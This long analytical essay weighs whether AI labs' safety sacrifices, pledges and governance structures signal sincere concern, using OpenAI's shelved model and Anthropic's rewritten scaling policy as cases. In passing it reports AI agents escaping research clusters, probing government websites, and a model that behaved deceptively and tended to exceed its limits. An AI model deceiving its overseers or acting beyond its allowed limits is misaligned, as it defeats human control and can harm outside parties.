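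The model had commercial appeal. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it push through obstacles. A lab that cared only about benchmark scores might have accepted an agent that was more likely to exceed its limits.

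But these faults were also defects in the product, since a business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts needs to know what the agent did with them. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within its limits, only weeks after OpenAI's agents were in the news for probing government websites, would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its share price. OpenAI was privately owned, but it was raising money from investors who could read the same news.

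Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than the word "cancelled" suggests, because the company had other new models to sell. Soon afterwards, at its developer conference, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to its cheaper model, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to build later versions on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it did not lose the money it had spent training that base model.

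The replacement came on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI said the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also cut Astra's price by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Sol cost a quarter as much per token as Astra and scored within half a point of it on a coding test. If the gap between the two models was nearly as small in September, many customers would have lost little by not having GPT-6.1 Astra.

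The replacement therefore came 17 to 47 days after the planned release, depending on the October date OpenAI had in mind. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 5% to a $40 billion run rate, beyond what customers spent on the other models, shelving it cost about $90 million to $260 million in sales. On 28 September OpenAI could not be sure how quickly it would repair the model, and if it expected to need three months, the expected loss was nearer $500 million. Competition may have made the decision harder. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model available until GPT-6.2.

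If 90% of sincere labs and 65% of profit-only labs would have shelved the model, an observer who started at even odds would end up 58% confident that the lab was sincere. OpenAI held back one badly behaved model, but its November release suggests that it did not slow the growth of its models' abilities. Both GPT-6.2 models have the Critical rating for hacking, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters.

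### Offers to slow down together

By September both companies were also saying that the whole industry should slow down. OpenAI wrote that developers could not responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". In August, Anthropic had distinguished pacing within one company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the field as soon as possible.

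On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal regardless of what its rivals did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

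Anthropic took the same position when it addressed investors. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will host evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that its core plan is to "close the loop", using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Slowing down is consistent with that plan only if its rivals also slow down.

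A conditional offer to slow down is cheap when others are unlikely to accept it. Suppose that slowing down for six months would cost a lab $5 billion if it acted alone, but only $1 billion if its rivals slowed down too, because nobody would overtake it. If the offer depends on five rivals and each independently has an even chance of accepting, all five accept about 3% of the time, so the offer's expected cost is about $31 million. Favorable coverage and goodwill from worried officials could easily be worth more than that, so a lab that cared only about profit would make the offer as readily as a sincere one.

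An industry-wide condition also lets any single company prevent the slowdown. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and no lab can see how much its rivals are training. Anthropic's insistence on a lawful and verifiable mechanism addresses these serious obstacles, but it also means the company is unlikely to have to slow down soon.

The evaluators are a better signal because Anthropic's commitment does not depend on anyone else. They also come close to meeting Spence's condition that a signal must be more costly for those who lack the trait. An honest lab loses some staff time and secrecy by letting outsiders watch its work, but a lab that cuts corners also risks exposure. That risk depends on whether the evaluators have free access and can publish what they find. A company that chooses them, pays them and approves their reports has little to fear. Altman's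 promise to match the commitment makes it more useful for safety but less useful for telling the two labs apart.

### Why a sincere lab might refuse to pause alone

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its RSP to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped the promise in February. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the careful developer would lose customers, researchers and influence, and the least careful would set the pace. Axios recounted this argument when OpenAI delayed Astra.

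The argument that a pause would achieve little is strongest when several labs are close together. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were surpassing each other's best models within weeks. If either had stopped for two months, the other would have led, and the world's most capable model would have been about as capable as it would have been without the pause. The safety value *v* of such a pause is small even to a lab that cares a great deal about safety, so a sincere lab could reasonably refuse, and its refusal is weak evidence about its motives. But any lab can use this argument, including one that would never have paused anyway.

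The argument about rivals applies much less to dangers that come from a lab's own systems. When OpenAI's agents were escaping from its research clusters, OpenAI could end that danger by switching them off, whatever Google or DeepSeek did. The summer pauses therefore made sense without an agreement, and a lab could not use its rivals as an excuse for not pausing.

Anthropic could afford a longer pause than it usually suggests. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its cloud contracts would cost roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it cannot cancel most of them, but it could use the chips to serve customers while it paused training. Shareholders could not easily force it to resume, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share. Competition is therefore the main obstacle to a pause of a few months.

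Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried to test OpenAI's sincerity by inviting Altman to support his petition if he had meant what he said about slowing down. This was a poor test because a court order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. An offer with a condition that might be met would be a fairer test. If Anthropic had offered to slow down for six months if OpenAI did the same, other rivals would have gained ground on both, and the slowdown might have cost Anthropic $2 billion instead of $1 billion. Altman had just agreed with Amodei in public, so the chance of acceptance might have been one in two. The expected cost would then have been $1 billion, more than thirty times that of the industry-wide offer, and a lab that cared only about profit would have been much less likely to make that offer to OpenAI.

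## Safety pledges that were later withdrawn

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was probably the best-known safety pledge by any AI lab. The company withdrew it in February 2026, before it had ever forced a pause. OpenAI and Google have also dropped or loosened promises, including some about military work. A lab that turns away a customer loses money immediately, whereas a lab that makes a pledge gets credit immediately and loses money only if circumstances later call for the sacrifice and the lab makes it.

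### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also committed to testing its models at least every three months, and whenever their effective computing power had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in computing power away from being dangerous.

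If a test triggered and stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once it had shown that the test was too cautious or put the safeguards in place. If a model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out rating its own models as safer on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous. It feared that doing so would start a "race to the bottom". It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception it described was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic could amend the policy at any time if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with the power to choose directors.

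Anthropic publicized its commitment to pause more than its right to change that commitment. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement it prepared for the British government, described the commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. When another skeptic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, an Anthropic researcher replied that they were very clear and that the skeptic could not have read the document.

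By October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had widened its emergency exception, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own, but would then have to press the US government for regulation. This clause was in a footnote. On the opening page of version 2.1 (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

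### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates Anthropic's plans, which it intends to follow whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer protect its weights against nearly all state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects at that stage, keep detailed logs of its AI development, and report on the results. It promises unconditionally to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons.

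Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and will publicly grade itself against. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

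The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could transform AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it has matched them. In both cases Anthropic judges the evidence itself. Readers wondered whether it could still pause in other circumstances, and in April the company clarified that it could do so whenever it saw fit.

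Anthropic dropped one safety threshold when it was close to imposing a new obligation. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For a model that could, the old policy required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, it dropped that threshold and kept a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The old threshold would not have required a pause by itself, and Anthropic had just published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covers much of what the formal case would have.

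### Anthropic's reasons

On the day of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) published its assessment of the old policy. It thought the policy had made the company build better safeguards and had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But it also thought that tests had been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

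Besides these difficulties, Anthropic argued that a careful lab that paused alone would hand the lead to a careless one. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and was not at the company when it made the original promises, said the old policy gave Anthropic a strong incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a pause.

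The argument about impossible safeguards is the strongest of these. A promise to wait for protections nobody knows how to build could become a promise to stop indefinitely, and Anthropic had left the safeguards beyond ASL-3 largely undefined. It could have defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought that would betray the spirit of the policy. The argument about competition is harder to accept as something Anthropic learned later, since it had considered rivals in 2023 and had refused to treat their recklessness as an excuse. It could not have known then how little governments would do. It also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

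### Critics and defenders

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still thought it had broken them. He expected this to make it harder for outsiders to trust the company and for labs and governments to cooperate. He sees what remains as only statements of intent, no longer commitments, so people must decide whether they trust Anthropic's leaders to choose well. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a real cost.

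Mowshowitz's description fits the decision to train or release a model, which now depends on Anthropic's judgment in nearly every case. It fits the procedures less well, because outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appears on time, and an outside party is supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Mowshowitz allows that the new commitments count for more than zero.

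Other critics thought the old policy had been unworkable from the start and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted to hold the company responsible because it had benefited from the promise for more than two years. The promise had made it easier for people worried about AI to work there and quieted some who might otherwise have campaigned against the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but liked it more on closer reading. They thought a lab that could not meet its own standard could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and claim that its extra risk was small, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They also worried less than others about losing the pause commitment because they had never thought a pause likely. That is a reasonable defense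 of the rewrite, but it weakens the case for the original pledge, because Anthropic deserved little credit for making the promise if informed observers expected it to find a way around it.

### What a revocable pledge costs

Suppose that keeping a pledge would cost a lab 1,000 when the pledge binds, that is, when circumstances call for the promised sacrifice. Breaking it would cost only 50 in lost reputation. If the lab breaks it with probability *q*, its expected cost is

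1,000(1 − *q*) + 50*q*.

| Probability of breaking the pledge (*q*) | Expected cost when it binds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 525 |
| 1 | 50 |

Sincere and insincere labs can publish the same pledge. If the pledge binds, a lab that intends to keep its word four times out of five expects a cost of 810, while a lab with no such intention expects a cost of 50. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will bind, the expected costs at the time of the promise fall to 81 and 5. If the promise also earns 30 in goodwill from recruits, officials and customers, the insincere lab gains 25 and the sincere lab loses 51, so the sincere lab must value the pledge's effect on safety enough to make up that loss.

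In Spence's model, a signal is informative when it is harder for insincere senders than for sincere ones. A pledge that is easy to break does the reverse, burdening sincere labs more because they would keep it, so outsiders learn almost nothing about a lab's motives when it makes one. If 95% of sincere labs and 90% of labs motivated only by profit would publish such a pledge, publishing it raises the probability that a lab is sincere from 50% to about 51%.

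If breaking a pledge costs a lab 50 and keeping it costs 1,000, a lab that cares only about profit will break it. A sincere lab will keep it only if it values the safety effect at more than 950, so keeping the pledge is strong evidence of sincerity. Breaking it is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a lab that values the effect at 400 would also break it. If breaking the pledge cost 1,200, every lab would keep it, whatever its motive.

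Anthropic's record is consistent with a small penalty for withdrawing a pledge. It kept its pledge in May 2025, when that meant activating ASL-3 safeguards at what it later called "reasonable costs", but withdrew the part that might have required it to stop. A sincere company with limited means and a company that cared only about profit would both have done this, since each keeps its promises while they require little sacrifice.

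The penalty for the rewrite is hard to measure. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and within three days Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands had received far more coverage than the rewrite. Businesses seldom buy a coding tool because its maker might one day stop training models, so the damage was probably confined to researchers, officials and people who follow AI safety closely. Anthropic cares about those people's opinion, but they provide little of its revenue.

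### Other promises that labs dropped

An earlier assurance from Anthropic had weakened before the RSP did. Around 2022, some people questioned whether a safety-minded company should be building powerful models at all, and Anthropic employees told them the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The company's published version was weaker. In *Core views* (March 2023), it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its competitors on most common tests.

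Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on who said what in private. No public text contains an explicit commitment not to release the best model. Mowshowitz, who had believed there was one, argues that Anthropic must have known how many people shared that belief and did nothing to correct it. An assurance like this commits a company to very little, since the company can later deny having made it.

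| Lab | Earlier position | Changed | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | January 2024 | No use to develop weapons or to harm people |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025 | Human oversight, and respect for international law and human rights |
| OpenAI | Fixed safeguards for dangerous models | April 2025 | Safeguards may loosen if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
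| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | February 2026 | Delay only under conditions that depend on rivals |

OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its usage policy without an announcement, and reporters noticed. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, which would have been hard to accept under the old wording. OpenAI had no such contract to refuse when it adopted the ban, and it dropped the ban as the business became available. A lab with a high *q* would behave this way, but so would a lab that had honestly changed its mind about working with democratic governments.

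Google adopted its weapons pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The pledge was more than symbolic, because it lasted more than six years and covered a line of business that Google was already in.

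The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, make sure that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Three months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the stronger safeguards, though it could have tried to argue that other developers had already released similar systems without them.

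### Past sacrifices, new pledges and other labs

A lab that withdraws a pledge does not recover what it has already given up. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the necessary certifications, which reduced its chance of winning, so its expected loss was smaller than the contract's full value. Google's 2025 change to those principles did not alter whatever the decision showed about its leaders in 2018. Similarly, Anthropic's delay of the first Claude and its ban on Chinese-owned customers never depended on its promise to pause.

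A reversal can still lower an observer's opinion of the lab as a whole. Suppose 60% of sincere labs and 85% of profit-only labs would have withdrawn the pledge in Anthropic's position. An observer who was 70% confident in the company's sincerity because of its earlier sacrifices would then be 62% confident. The drop is modest because most sincere labs would also have withdrawn the pledge.

New pledges lose more of their value as signals. An observer who raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 should lower their estimate of the expected cost of a similar promise from 810 to 430. People judging Anthropic's later offers to slow down if its rivals do, and even its unconditional promise to admit outside evaluators, have seen it revise a bolder commitment. A lab may also lose less by breaking a second promise than by breaking the first, because it has less trust left. Anthropic can recover some trust by making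 smaller promises and keeping them. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals in its Roadmap. One required only that it launch some security research projects. The other was an internal report on how data storage could improve its safeguards, and two months later the company imposed the 30-day storage rule that put off some of its customers.

Rivals also respond when a lab reverses a pledge. Williams and Freund say that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like the RSP, and fear that some will cite Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their own without adding Risk Reports or anything similar. The influence has run in both directions. Anthropic added its escape clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one six months later, and Anthropic dropped the pause ten months after that.

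Clauses that release a lab from its pledge when a competitor abandons its own make the pledges depend on one another. Suppose three labs, each deciding independently, would keep their safeguards with a probability of 80%. If one lab's failure releases the other two, and both then drop their safeguards, all three pledges survive only when no lab fails, which happens 51% of the time. Each pledge is then much less likely to hold, even though no lab has become less careful. Each clause is easy to defend individually, but together they make the industry's standard depend on its least reliable lab.

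### Telling a change of mind from a broken promise

A sincere lab should revise a policy when it learns that the policy does not work, but a lab that cares only about profit will give the same reason for revising a policy that has become expensive, because it is the most respectable reason available. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text of the announcement which kind of lab wrote it.

Timing is some evidence of a lab's motives. Changing a rule in the week it starts to constrain the lab looks more opportunistic than changing it long before, when the lab gains little immediate profit. By this standard, the February 2026 rewrite compares well with the narrowing of the ASL-3 security standard, which came eight days before Anthropic announced that it had met the standard. But Anthropic's statements suggest that it expected the costly levels to arrive soon, and one threshold was already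 close.

Anthropic's later conduct is more useful evidence of its sincerity. If the company believes that only collective action can make AI safe, it should spend money and political capital on getting regulation, including regulation that hurts its own sales. Williams and Freund judged in March that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. They also thought it could have made more unconditional promises that rivals could not make harder to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's safety goals. Anthropic did tighten the policy slightly after the rewrite. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

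The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a delay under one of the two remaining conditions. Because OpenAI is so close behind or ahead, Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacks "a significant lead" and therefore has no duty to delay.

### What is harder to reverse

Anthropic's ownership structure is harder to change than its policies. The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its board to balance profit against its stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. In *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the Irish Times expected it to become the most valuable company of that type, and to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

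Two special shares keep those investors from taking control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, holds one, which lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors (Financial Express). The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The 50.1% does not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*).

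The founders' share is poor evidence of sincerity because founders who care only about money or power also like to keep control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared the arrangement with those of companies that make no comparable claims about safety. The Trust's share is better evidence because the founders created it to give outsiders a power over the board that they could have kept. An ordinary startup would have had no reason to do so.

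How much they gave up depends on how the Trust uses its power. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but directors it has chosen could. The Trust was slow to act in its early years. Critics complained that it had appointed one director when it was entitled to choose three of the five, and that none of the remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI. Anthropic's general counsel said in 2024 that even directors chosen by the Trust would owe duties to the stockholders. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

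The Trust's right to choose most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee. Under the same filing, once most of the founders have left and their share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An outsider would then need to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors, and would also face the Trust's majority.

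These arrangements protect the company's mission from shareholders, takeovers and impatient investors. They do much less to stop the people who made a pledge from withdrawing it. The board approves changes to the RSP and must consult the Trust, but does not need its consent. The company removed the pause commitment through this procedure, with no hostile shareholder involved. Founder control makes it less likely that new owners will abandon a promise, but it does not stop the founders from reconsidering it.

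The law makes safety pledges slightly harder to withdraw. California's SB 53, which Anthropic says its RSP influenced, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, and $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of a pause. Anthropic could make the RSP much harder to weaken by giving the Trust a veto over such changes, or by writing a duty to delay into its corporate charter, where changing it would take more than a board vote. So far it has given the Trust a say over reviewers, but not a veto.

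## Private benefits that offset the sacrifices

Almost every sacrifice described so far brought the lab something in return, such as loyal staff, weaker competitors or good publicity. The same few sources of private benefit, *b*, recur across cases. Companies in other industries gain from good conduct in similar ways, and economists have long asked why companies do good and whether it is profitable.

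### Why companies do good

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered three explanations for corporate social responsibility in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010). The first is long-term profit. Managers who worry too much about the next quarter neglect customers' trust and the risk of lawsuits, so a company that behaves better may also earn more over time. The second is delegated philanthropy, in which customers, employees or investors who care about a cause accept higher prices, lower pay or lower returns from a company that serves it. The third is that executives or directors spend shareholders' money on causes they believe in.

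Only the third explanation requires a company's leaders to give up profit. Under the long-term profit explanation, *b* exceeds *c*, so a lab that cared only about money would act too. Delegated philanthropy is harder to recognize. Suppose 500 researchers each accept $200,000 a year less than a rival offers because they want to work at a careful lab. The researchers' sacrifice saves their employer $100 million a year, and its leaders can spend up to that much on safety without giving up profit or caring about safety themselves.

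According to *The Economic Case for CSR*, early research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) treated shareholders' interests as opposed to everyone else's. Later work argued that firms can "do well by doing good". The average effect looks small. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 studies in 2009 and found an average correlation of 0.13 between companies' social and financial performance, which would account for less than 2% of the variation in financial results. Part of that correlation may exist because profitable companies can afford more good deeds.

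Caroline Flammer (2015) compared companies whose shareholders narrowly passed proposals on social responsibility with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. Share prices rose at the companies that passed them, and sales and labor productivity later grew. Her results suggest that good conduct can be profitable, mainly by winning over customers and staff. But these proposals are usually modest, so the results may reveal little about decisions as large as refusing the Pentagon.

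### Business customers

Businesses want AI agents that do what they are asked and nothing else. Amodei told *Fortune* that Anthropic succeeded commercially because it aimed to build safe AI, and companies want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Demand for Claude has been strong. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, according to The Indian Express's report on the S-1. But these figures don't show how much of the demand came from safety and how much from Claude's skill at programming.

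Customers also benefit from only some kinds of safety. A bank gains from a model that stays within its instructions, but it gains nothing directly when Claude refuses to help with a biological weapon or when Anthropic turns away a Chinese manufacturer. Buyers also seem to pay little attention to outside safety ratings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation still rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Tech Trenches. A small penalty for the low score could go unnoticed in growth that fast, but a large one would have been visible.

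A reputation for care could still be worth a lot in total. If it brought in 2% of the roughly $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026, that was $700 million in sales. A single sacrifice usually adds only a little to that reputation, so counting the whole $700 million for each one would greatly overstate *b*. The exception is a decision so public that the opposite choice would have ruined the reputation, as giving in to the Pentagon might have done.

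Accidents may also hurt a lab more if it has a reputation for caution. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects failures by AI agents to hurt investors through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, slower deployments and lost trust. He also calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. If customers hold Anthropic to a higher standard than its rivals, Anthropic gains more than they do from the same safeguard, so adopting it is weaker evidence of a sincere motive.

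### Researchers

The evidence that caution helps with recruiting is better. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI, and that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Rapidly rising shares would also persuade people to stay, so the company's mission doesn't explain the whole gap, but controlled experiments suggest that it could explain some of it. Vanessa Burbano (2016), for example, found that online workers asked for lower pay after learning about an employer's charitable work.

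Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* applied this reasoning to the Pentagon refusal, calling it strategic rather than ideological, partly because it was popular with technical staff. The argument is plausible. If researchers would leave a lab that broke its word, even a cynical chief executive has to keep it, so the lab's conduct becomes more predictable but its leaders' motives become harder to see.

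Anthropic's political positions may also make recruiting harder. In its S-1, the company warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, US officials approved 219 people to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. That equals about 4% of its 5,300 staff, though some of those people may have left and others hold different visas. Such actions would affect only a small part of the workforce, but probably a disproportionate share of its researchers.

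### Scarcity, liability and convenient reasons

Restricting a product can raise its price. While only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for its best public model. This earned Anthropic more per chip only if Mythos needed less than five times as many chips for the same work. If it needed four times as many, Anthropic earned 25% more per chip. Any such gain was brief, because nine weeks later the company sold a model of the same class to the public for 60% less. Anthropic probably gained more from the publicity than from the higher price.

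Safety measures can also reduce a lab's legal costs. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its 2025 revenue, to settle copyright claims over pirated books (Wilcox 2026, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*). Harm from a model could cost far more. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). An uninsured lab has to pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them.

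But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a safeguard removes a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth $10 billion a year to society, but at most $1.5 billion a year to the owners of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If it costs $4 billion a year, a lab that cares only about profit will leave it out. Fear of lawsuits can therefore explain precautions against ordinary accidents better than it can explain expensive precautions against the worst disasters, so those expensive precautions are stronger evidence of sincerity.

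A lab delayed by an ordinary problem, such as a chip shortage, may claim that it is delaying for safety. The private benefit is avoiding embarrassment, which matters most to a company that is raising money. The leaked draft about the cost of running Mythos is the clearest evidence that this could have happened at Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a safety reason given there deserves more trust than one in a blog post. Security was therefore probably a real concern, though protecting a valuable model from theft also benefits the company commercially.

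### Favor and disfavor in Washington

A lab that officials trust might expect lighter enforcement, government contracts and a say in new rules, but Anthropic's positions mostly had the opposite effect in Washington. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, saw the company as one of the "AI doomers" and took its hiring of three former Biden officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. Amodei did not attend a White House dinner in September 2025 for technology executives who were friendlier to the administration.

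Anthropic warned in its S-1 that political hostility might have consequences including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The contract risk is the smallest of these, since government agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The company also told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors received.

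A prospectus is poor evidence of what Anthropic expected when it took these positions. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. By October 2026, the Pentagon dispute had already happened. Relations with the White House had also improved by then. Amodei attended Trump's meeting with AI executives in September, after a private dinner with him.

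### The regulatory-capture argument

Anthropic has given up money and goodwill to support AI rules. On 8 September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which became California's safety-framework law. It had also opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI rules. By then, Leading the Future, a rival network whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million to oppose such candidates.

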